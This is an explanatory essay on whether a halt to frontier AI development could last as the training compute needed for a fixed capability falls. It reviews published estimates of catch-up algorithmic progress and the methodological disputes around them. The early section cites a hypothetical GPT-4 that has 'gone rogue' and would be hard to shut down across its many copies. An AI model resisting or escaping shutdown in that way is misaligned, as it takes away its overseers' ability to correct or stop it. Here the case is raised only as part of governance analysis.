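# The falling cost of AI capabilities and whether a halt to AI development could last

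## What a halt stops and what it leaves running

In a halt to AI development, all developers would stop training systems more capable than those that already exist, and they would stop at the same time. People who favour a halt mostly want time to learn how to keep very capable systems under human control. Their proposals usually rely on the fact that training a leading model takes so much computing that it happens in a small number of large data centres, which governments can find. But the computing and money needed to reach any given level of ability shrink over time, as researchers improve their methods and chips get cheaper. Stopping the largest training runs does not by itself stop that decline. How long a halt could last depends a good deal on whether the decline would continue and who would benefit from it.

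Halting AI development is different from switching off one system. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* imagines an OpenAI engineer who finds that GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023, has "gone rogue". OpenAI would have to turn off ChatGPT and several programming interfaces, perhaps dozens of separate systems in data centres around the globe. Microsoft would have to turn off its own GPT-4 services, and somebody would have to track down experimental copies that neither company had catalogued. These are all copies of one existing model, whereas a halt has to bind anyone who could train a new one. In her talk *Building an Off Switch for AI*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield similarly distinguishes the technical problem of machines that resist being turned off from the governance problem of whether society can stop AI at all.

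A single cautious developer can stop on its own. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes two ways to do so. A developer that is ahead can use its lead for safety work, but only until its competitors catch up. Or it can drop out of the race, but those who stay in will go on creating the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, gives rough estimates for wider pauses. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Under a US–China pact without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor would likely catch up in a couple of years. A halt therefore has to restrain everyone able to train a comparable model, and falling costs keep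 adding to that group.

### Compute, efficiency and price

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). A home computer that performs a trillion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. The same computer would need more than 300,000 years for GPT-4, the first model whose training passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

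The frontier is the highest level of AI capability anyone has reached at a given time. On the narrow task of reading handwritten digits, for example, programs passed 99% accuracy on a standard test in the early 2000s and had almost no room left to improve. The frontier for general-purpose models has kept rising.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of training compute yields, given the methods and data in use. Pilz and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute later methods needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, matching it took 97.7% less compute, so a job that had taken a machine 44 days took about one.

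Hardware price-performance is the number of operations that a dollar of computing hardware buys. For the graphics processors commonly used in machine learning, it has doubled roughly every two years, so $10,000 buys about twice as much computing as it did two years earlier.

Improvements in hardware and in algorithms multiply. Money buys computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. Pilz and colleagues write this as *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)), where *i* is the investment, *f*<sub>h</sub> is the price-performance of hardware, *f*<sub>a</sub> is algorithmic efficiency, and *p* is the resulting performance. Both functions rise over time. Training a program to label photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

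Performance here means a direct score, such as a model's error rate at predicting text. Capability means what the model can do in the world, such as write working code. Performance tends to improve smoothly, but a capability can appear rather suddenly once performance passes some level.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Cheaper training helps small developers reach results that were once out of their range, but it also improves the results of larger ones. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) describes both effects for data, and the same reasoning applies to compute. Let *f*(*d*) be the performance a developer gets from an amount of data *d*, with more data always giving better performance. An efficiency gain makes *d* as useful as some larger amount *g*(*d*) was before. A developer with the same data now gets *f*(*g*(*d*)),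 which is more than *f*(*d*). This is the performance effect. The old result also now takes less data, which is the access effect. If everyone can use the new method, everyone's performance improves and the ranking stays the same.

Pilz and colleagues applied this to money spent on compute. As efficiency improves, more actors can afford a given capability (the access effect), and a given budget buys more capability (the performance effect). In their illustration, efficiency improves in steps while three actors' budgets stay fixed: a large investor that trains at the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. Any model above a certain level of performance has "Capability X". The table adds a column for a halted investor, which is not in their illustration. It assumes that the halt starts when the large investor has reached X and binds nobody else.

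| Step | Large investor, no halt | Large investor, halted | Secondary actor | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below X | below X | below X | below X |
| 1 | reaches X | reaches X and stops | below X | below X |
| 2 | above X | at X | reaches X | below X |
| 3 | well above X | at X | above X | reaches X |

Without a halt, X spreads to everyone and the large investor still leads. Its lead is wider than the table shows because budgets grow. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that efficiency gains encourage this growth in spending. Leading developers also keep many of their best methods secret.

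A lead of this kind can protect others. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the owner of the strongest model could use it to find software vulnerabilities before people with weaker models exploit them, though they doubt this would work in every field and are particularly worried about biology. Under a halt, the leader stops advancing, while the access effect continues for everyone outside the agreement. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern in tasks with a natural performance ceiling, like digit reading, where the leader has little room left to improve and the rest catch up. A halt sets a ceiling by law, but people who ignore it can exceed it, as the secondary actor in the table has by step 3.

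### The argument that a halt expires

Set out in steps, the case against a lasting halt runs like this:

1. A halt fixes the frontier but not the cost of reaching it.
2. That cost falls every year.
3. A lower cost brings more actors within reach of the frontier.
4. Once the actors are numerous enough and their equipment small enough, no authority can find or restrain them all.
5. So a halt limited to today's large developers expires.

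Whether AI capabilities keep getting cheaper during a halt depends mostly on how governments write it. If a halt only stops large training runs, costs can keep falling, because algorithms and hardware would still improve, as Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a debate about pausing AI, points out. Stricter proposals try to prevent this. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* calls for a ceiling on training compute that drops as training methods improve, and Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as training. Anyone who argues that falling costs would undermine a halt of this kind has to show that the extra rules would fail, which is harder.

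The past fall in the cost of AI capabilities is about as well supported as anything in this field. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. It is less certain that this would continue under a halt, because those gains came while developers were also building ever larger data centres. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether the gains would have come more slowly without that construction. Good evidence that they would have, or that researchers need frontier-sized experiments to find new methods, would seriously weaken the case that costs would keep falling, since a halt would stop both the construction and the experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), however, concludes that only very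 tight limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model developed under American export controls on chips, is evidence both for and against the claim that lower costs bring in more actors. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the model's final training run took 2.788 million processor-hours, against 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A developer short of hardware had trained a frontier model with a fraction of the computing. But DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at large scale. If that is typical, the savings in computing go mainly to organisations that already own big clusters, and a person with one workstation gains little. Secrecy, or a shortage of good data or of engineers who can manage a large run, would also limit how many new actors lower costs bring in.

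People can also get capable models without paying the full cost of training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model once its developer publishes the trained parameters. A developer can use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one) to achieve similar abilities with much less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways to stay under a regulatory threshold. These routes make the premise stronger than a comparison of training budgets suggests.

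The claim that authorities eventually lose track of the actors is partly technical and partly political. Barnett writes that in the extreme case where a single consumer graphics processor could train a catastrophically dangerous model, controls on compute would likely become infeasible. Matthew Barnett, a different author, makes the political argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he calculates that about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much compute cost on the order of $1 million when he wrote. He infers that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he admits this is uncertain. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* replies that regulation could well stifle this one field while the rest of society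 carries on as before.

Advocates of a halt mostly accept the direction of this trend but dispute how far it has gone. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for stopping, the page *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* answers its title with "By acting soon." A few manufacturers make the chips that matter, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells some of the key technology for making them. The page adds that this is "not permanent", and that a halt is already harder than it would have been in 2020 or 2023. Evidence of a minimum amount of compute below which no method produces a dangerous system would weaken the premise. If that minimum were well above what a small group can hide, the search for violators would stay manageable indefinitely. Nobody has established that such a minimum exists or where it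 would be.

This conclusion applies only to a halt confined to today's large developers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis, considers halting chip production instead. Dangerous AI may need more hardware than the world has built so far, in which case a moratorium on production might delay it by decades, even without control of existing chips or limits on research. Carlsmith expects multi-decade halts to be difficult to sustain, but still thinks temporary restraint can make a significant difference.

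### Reaching the stopped frontier and passing it

Suppose that some years into a halt, a small company outside the agreement trains a model as good as the best one that existed when the halt began. Under most proposals, the halt would not yet have failed. Scher and colleagues, for example, want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they would leave existing systems in use. The company has reproduced something that people already had, but it now controls the model itself. A provider that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and cut customers off, and nobody can do that to a company running its own. The event is mainly a warning unless the best models at the start of the halt could already help design a weapon, in which case reproducing that ability would be a serious harm in itself.

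The warning may come late, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as actual training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If methods improve threefold in the year after the company matches the stopped frontier, the same chips give it three times the frontier's effective compute, and nothing technical marks the point at which it passes the frontier. A larger budget has the same effect. The danger is greatest in a case Barnett singles out, where the stopped frontier already includes models that can do AI research, because whoever reaches that level again also gains help in going further.

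Passing a frontier is nevertheless harder than reaching it again. A follower knows that the target can be reached and can often read how others did it. It can also distil from existing models, whereas a developer trying to pass the stopped frontier has no better model to learn from. The usual measurements of falling cost record how much less compute it takes to match a capability that somebody has already demonstrated. They can therefore be used to estimate when a follower would reach the frontier again. Estimating when it would pass the frontier requires the further assumption that new progress would take as little compute as catching up.

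## How fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an existing capability, expressed as a factor. At a factor of 3, a capability that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP this year takes about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> next year. Studies of language models up to 2023 estimate a factor of roughly 3. Studies of newer models mostly estimate between 6 and 20, though one average is near 60. All these estimates have wide margins of error. Some researchers instead give a halving time. A halving time of *h* months is a yearly factor of 2<sup>12/*h*</sup>, so eight months means a factor of 2.8 and two months means 64.

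Nearly all the estimates use one of two methods. Anson Ho, who has used both, calls them "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics" in his 2026 guide for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Line-fitting tracks the models that reach a given level of capability with the least training compute. Scaling-law fitting uses an equation that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data and its date.

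### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

Line-fitting takes four steps:

1. Choose a capability level, such as a certain score on a test.
2. List the models that reach it, each with its release date and training compute.
3. Go through the list in order of release, and keep only the models that took less compute than every model before them.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against the date for those models and fit a straight line. If the line drops by one power of ten a year, the compute needed for that level falls tenfold a year.

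Most studies repeat this for several levels and average the slopes.

The oldest well-known result of this kind comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which tracked the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later designs until each matched AlexNet by including the right label in its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They calculated the compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen by 97.7%, or a factor of 44. That is a fall of about 1.7 times a year, or a halving every 16 months. Hardware improvements at the rate of Moore's law would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper over those seven years.

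Even in this controlled setting, small choices affected the answer. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44 times to 30. A minor change to the training schedule that made the newer designs learn faster early on often raised their measured efficiency by two to four times. The choice of performance target matters still more, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that it can change the result by around a factor of ten. Progress in methods looks small if older methods can reach the target with a bit more compute, but enormous if the target is so hard that they might need an absurd amount.

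### Fitting a scaling law that improves with time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used the other method. They measured performance by loss, which is a number for how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Earlier experiments had shown that loss falls in a regular way as developers enlarge a model and its training data. Ho and colleagues took that scaling law and let the usefulness of each parameter and each token grow over time:

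*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sub>eff</sub><sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sub>eff</sub><sup>β</sup>

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* · e<sup>α′(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>  and  *D*<sub>eff</sub> = *D* · e<sup>β′(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>

The symbols mean the following:

- *L* is the model's loss per token on the test text.
- *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an unlimited model with unlimited data.
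- *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *A* and *B* are constants that set how much loss comes from the model being finite and from the data being finite.
- α and β are exponents that set how quickly those two losses shrink as *N* and *D* grow.
- *Y* is the date of the model and *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a reference year.
- α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates that better methods add to parameters and to data.
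- *N*<sub>eff</sub> and *D*<sub>eff</sub> are the effective parameters and effective data: the amounts that would have given the same loss with the methods of the reference year.

Training compute is roughly 6*ND* for models of this type, so effective compute grows at the rate α′ + β′, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (α′ + β′) years. The fit estimates the products αα′ and ββ′, and dividing these by α and β gives the growth rates. The study's central values give 0.004 / 0.068 ≈ 0.06 for parameters and 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90 for data. The sum is 0.96 a year, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. The study's own median is 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year.

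These numbers come from about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, each with a score on one of three standard collections of English text. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the equation and kept one that predicted held-out models well. It leaves out *E*, which could not be estimated reliably from the data. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. As a check, they also fitted lines to models that matched three older systems. The halving times were 5.9 months for GPT-2's level of performance, 6.9 for Gopher's and 14.9 for Megatron-LM's, so the choice of reference model alone changed the rate by a factor of 2.5.

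This result has two limits when applied today. First, the study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the later tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Second, the smooth trend implies a reduction in training compute of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the data shows a reduction even half that size. Ho and colleagues warn that their work is not compelling evidence that a very small model can match a much larger one if given every modern method.

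### Estimates from newer models

Loss on old text collections is of little use for comparing recent models, and most tests of practical skill last only a year or two before models approach full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by combining 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Many of the models had taken several of the same tests, so a statistical fit could place every model and every test on that scale, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different exams.

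They then wrote a model's place on that line as *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* is the capability gained for a given proportional increase in compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods and data. They estimated *k* from families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. They had enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. That yearly rise increases capability as much as multiplying compute by e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

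That sixfold figure depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate *k*. The rate is 5 times a year with Llama, 4 with Llama 2 and 20 with Llama 3.1, and with error margins the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much. When they estimated *k* from all models at once, the rate dropped to between 2.7 and 3.5. They expected this estimate to be too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. They also fitted lines to ten bands of capability, which gave rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. They put these results in an appendix because they considered them unreliable.

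Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought line-fitting deserved more weight. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he applied it to models from 2023 to 2025, using training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line to the fall in training compute over time. The median was a 16-fold fall per year. The mean, weighted towards the capability levels he trusted more, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. He forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

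As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By his estimate, Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about one-eleventh as much, and did better on the tests. At that pace, the training compute needed for a fixed capability would fall by a factor of about 46 per year.

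In his survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, counting all training compute, including post-training. He presents this as a personal judgement that might change from day to day. One of his cross-checks compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Comparing that jump with the gains that OpenAI's older models got from extra compute gives a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

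| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, line-fitting | Ten bands of capability | 10 (median) | 2–400 |
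| Scher, in MIRI's post, line-fitting | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16 (median), 57 (weighted mean) | not given |
| Scher, in MIRI's post, forecast | Personal judgement | 20 | 2–200 |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI, 2026 | Personal judgement | 10 | 2–50 |

The estimates Barnett collected range from 3, in the 2024 study, to 60, which is Scher's weighted mean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more conservative range of 2 to 6.

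Much of the gap between the older and newer figures probably arises because the newer ones count more sources of progress. Post-training accounts for a good part of newer models' benchmark scores but doesn't improve the older measure. Scher says he should have known that his earlier belief in a factor of 3 was too low for total progress, since it rested on pre-training alone. The newer figures therefore don't necessarily mean that progress sped up, and the 2024 study looked for an acceleration and found no strong evidence of one. Anson Ho thinks the pace may also have risen in recent years, but there is too little public data on post-training compute to tell.

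Some evidence points to lower rates. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score achievable with a given amount of pre-training compute. When fitted on earlier generations of models and tested on later ones, this boundary held to within 2% on four of six tasks, but in mathematics it kept rising. If newer models score no better with the same compute, the compute needed for a given score has not fallen much, at least for models near the boundary. This is hard to reconcile with a tenfold yearly fall for every skill, and it suggests that an average over many benchmarks hides large differences between skills.

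*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates improvements that all developers share from those specific to one developer or model. Over the period it covers, shared improvements made compute only 7.5 times more productive. Yet the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000, because some developers and some individual models were far more efficient than the rest. At any one time, one developer could need up to 61 times as much compute as another for the same capability. Line-fitting uses only the model that needed the least compute at each date, so it reflects exceptionally efficient models. This makes it suitable for estimating when *anyone* could match a frontier that had stopped advancing, but it overstates how fast an average developer would get there.

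### Catching up is not the same as moving the frontier

Researchers also use "algorithmic progress" to mean how much further the best developers could get with a fixed amount of compute because their methods improved. This is harder to measure than catch-up progress, which researchers can calculate from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. To say that moving from 2023 methods to 2025 methods helps as much as ten times the compute, they need to know what the 2023 methods would have achieved with ten times the compute. Nobody trained a model that way, so researchers train small models and extrapolate.

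The difficulty lies partly in how algorithmic progress is defined. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a 2024 essay on Anson Ho's website, compares two measures of improvement between 2020 and 2024: the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance, and the compute that 2024 methods save in matching 2020 performance. The two measures agree only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If newer methods save proportionally more compute in large training runs, as several studies now suggest, the saving is smaller for someone reproducing an old result with little compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual constant-rate model misspecified for this reason.

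The two rates could differ in either direction. Catching up may well be faster, since followers can learn from leaders. But if extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, leaders may depend on better methods more than followers do. The Rosetta Stone paper gives a small example of how much the choice of models affects the estimate. It found a rate of 6 times a year using the most capable models at each date, and 9 times a year using the models with the best methods at each date, whatever their size.

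For matching a stopped frontier, the catch-up rate is the relevant one.

### Few models and some impossible slopes

Scher's results vary enormously between capability bands. Most bands in the lower and middle part of the index show training compute falling by a factor of 9 to 70 a year. The band starting at 25 points shows a factor of 210, the one at 45 points shows 30,000, and the next, at 50 points, shows only 2.1. Each trend line runs through only two to eight models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. When Scher included models with poorly known compute, the band at 50 points gave a yearly factor with sixteen zeros.

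Such numbers can arise when two companies develop models separately and one uses more training compute than the other. Anson Ho gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives a fall of 5<sup>12</sup> times a year, or about 240 million.

A commenter on Scher's post made a stronger version of this criticism, arguing that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. He said their developers were widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models would always look like a great advance on them. He suggested separate estimates for catching up with developers like these and for catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

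Scher reran the analysis without both models. The weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16. He noted that the bands at 30, 35 and 40 points, which contain neither model, still show falls of 17 to 26 times. He also recalculated each line with one model removed at a time. Most slopes stayed steep, but the one at 10 points, which rested on three models, became almost flat in the worst case. The commenter withdrew his claim about the two models, but thought the mean had dropped a lot for the loss of two data points. He preferred the median, which outliers affect less. He also agreed that a factor of 3 is too low for catch-up progress, so the remaining disagreement was about how much to correct the older estimate.

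Scher also said in his defence that he had never treated 16 to 60 as a finished answer. He wrote that the bands vary wildly, but that even the lower ones mostly lie above 3, which was enough to change his mind. That is a fair reason for raising the estimate, but it gives little help in choosing between 8 and 40.

### What the compute figures leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how much compute they use, so many of their best models are missing from these studies. OpenAI's o1, for example, would have been the first model in Grok 3's capability band, and plausibly took less compute to train than Grok 3. Starting from o1 would make the later fall look slower. The commenter expected the missing models to have the opposite effect overall, making the fall look slower than it was, because an efficient closed model can't lower the measured compute requirement if it is absent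 from the data. Determining which effect is larger would require the companies' compute figures.

Errors in the known compute figures are also a problem because they don't cancel out. The line is fitted to the models with the lowest compute at each capability level, so models with underestimated compute tend to be included and those with overestimated compute usually drop out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a fall of about 200 times a year, until he found that a couple of entries in the database were wrong.

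Post-training compute is mostly missing as well. Scher guesses that it was under 10% of pre-training compute for the great majority of the models he used, which would make it safe to ignore, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. If developers spend a growing share of their compute on post-training, counts of pre-training compute alone will overstate the savings.

### Training for the test

Benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness. Developers may train a model specifically for well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data over time, so later models trained with less compute look better than they are. The choice of tests also favors later models. The index Scher used includes tasks in which a model has to operate other software, and hardly any developer was training for those in 2023. The early models therefore score badly on these tasks, and a small later model passes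 them easily.

Scher accepts the first two points as important limitations. He partly defends the choice of tests, arguing that today's tests are the right ones for someone asking how cheaply a developer could reproduce today's most useful abilities next year. That makes his number more a forecast about current skills than a measure of general ability. Anson Ho thinks training for tests should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, because newer models carry their skills over to new tasks to some extent. Neither has a way to quantify the effect.

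### Whitfill's objection to the scaling-law method

The scaling-law method has a different weakness, which Parker Whitfill set out in a short mathematical paper. The 2024 equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, and this is plainly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds a term ε for how far a developer's methods are above or below the average of its year. To keep the algebra simple he looks only at the data half of the equation, which then becomes, in logarithms:

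ln *L* = ln *B* − β ln *D* − ββ′(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>) − βε

The 2024 fit leaves out the last term, which biases its estimate of progress in methods if ε is correlated with *D*. The two can be correlated because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes their success to data and underestimates progress in methods. If developers with good methods skip the expense of a large run because they are already ahead, the fit overestimates progress. Whitfill proves that under mild assumptions the error always has the opposite sign to the correlation between ε and ln *D*, and he suggests possible reasons for either sign.

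The error could be large. He simulated data in which methods improved by 45% a year, using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. The usual fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% a year when it was −0.5.

One clue suggests that the 2024 study overestimates progress. Experiments that hold the methods fixed, and so avoid this bias, put β at around 0.37, but the study found 0.04. The study divides by β to get the growth rate β′, so on a first pass its β′ is about nine times too high. Taken at face value, this correction would cut the yearly factor for data from about 2.5 to about 1.1 and leave almost no catch-up progress. Whitfill adds that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested one, which is that most of their models were small, in a range where it is hard to tell a steep scaling law from a shallow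 one. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, nevertheless calls the objection potentially quite devastating.

Whitfill says his point applies to almost all attempts to infer progress from existing models. But it seems to weaken line-fitting less than scaling laws, because line-fitting doesn't estimate β. Line-fitting compares the compute one developer used to reach a capability level with the smaller amount another used later. If the later developer was unusually skilled, that skill contributed to the saving, and someone worried about a halt would want to count it. The bias matters much more for estimating how fast *methods* improve. The observed savings are also too big for a rate of 1.1, at which an elevenfold saving like the one between the two Qwen models would take about 25 years. Whitfill's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the precise figure of 2.7, but it is only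 weak evidence that catch-up progress is close to zero.

### Compute moved from training to use

Recent "reasoning" models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. This lets a model trained with little compute do well on a hard test by using more compute each time it runs. Scher scored such models at their highest effort, so part of the drop he measured in training compute came from using more compute to run them.

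Scher's own pair of Qwen models shows the size of the effect. The older model generated about 8.5 million tokens to complete the tests in the index, and the newer one about 60 million. At prices Scher considers reasonable, that cost $3.40 and $38. The newer model took an eleventh of the training compute, but running the tests on it cost about eleven times as much. This makes the pair weaker evidence for a 46-fold yearly fall in training compute than it looks. The match between the two ratios is partly luck, though, because prices differ a lot between providers, and the newer model did do better.

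Scher replies that the cost of running a model is usually small compared with what a malicious group could afford. He cites a study in which language models broke into software at about $24 per successful attempt. He argues that for a catastrophic task, the important question is whether a model can do it at all. The commenter disagrees about current models, saying that running them costs enough to matter on the economically useful tasks at the edge of their abilities. A limit on training compute would not count the compute used to run models, so shifting compute from training to use helps people stay under the limit even when the total cost hardly changes.

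Prices offer an outside check, since they include the compute that a model spends on each answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an analysis of the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. For models that anyone can download, the paper puts the improvement at about 3 times a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, which is about 1.3 times a year. It notes that this is close to the 2024 estimate for language models and to an older one for image recognition, where compute halved every 9 months, and it treats the three as confirming each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects that kind of reasoning, arguing that halving times for training and for use measure different things and are similar by coincidence. Scher counts the price data as a small reason to lower his estimate.

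For a developer trying to match a frontier that has stopped advancing, this evidence suggests a reasonable middle estimate is that the training compute required falls by a factor of about 10 a year. This is close to Anson Ho's guess and the median from the Rosetta Stone bands, and somewhat below Scher's median, which most of the known distortions probably inflate. The pre-training and price data support a factor of 3 as a low case. Anyone planning a halt would also have to consider a factor of 20 or more, because a single very efficient developer is enough to bring the frontier within reach.

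### The forecast on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp

Scher and the commenter each predicted the least training compute needed to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index one year after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That model, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher predicted about 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The commenter predicted about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a 12.7-fold fall, with an interval from 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>. Despite their long argument about method, their predictions differed by less than a factor of two. However, the commenter expected the result to exaggerate true catch-up progress, for the reasons already given about tests and reasoning models.

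The forecast's date has passed, and nobody seems to have published a check. Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tests in 2026, and the top scores dropped to around 50, so looking for a score of 65 on the current index can't settle the prediction. Taking the 65 literally would imply that the strongest models of 2026 are weaker than a Chinese model from 2025.

To test the forecasts fairly, someone would have to score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the small models of 2026 on the same version of the index, then find the small model that at least matches DeepSeek's score with the least training compute. They would need to know that model's compute to within a factor of two or three, and such estimates are often unavailable. A result near 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would fit both forecasts. If no such model had used less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the yearly factor at this level would be below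 4, much closer to the 2024 estimate than to Scher's.

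## Where the savings come from and who can use them

A developer can match an old capability with less compute by using better training methods, using better data, or copying a model that already has the capability. The yearly factors for catch-up progress combine all three. Someone planning a halt needs to separate them, because an actor with little compute benefits fully from some and hardly at all from others.

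### Better methods, tested one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold saving implied by the trend that Ho and colleagues found in 2024. In small training runs, they could explain very little of it.

Most of the experiments were ablations, which involve taking one improvement out of a modern model and measuring how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. The improvements tested were to the function each artificial neuron applies, how the model tracks word order, the rescaling of signals between layers, the schedule for the size of training steps, and the rule for updating parameters. Most of these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the schedules made almost no difference.

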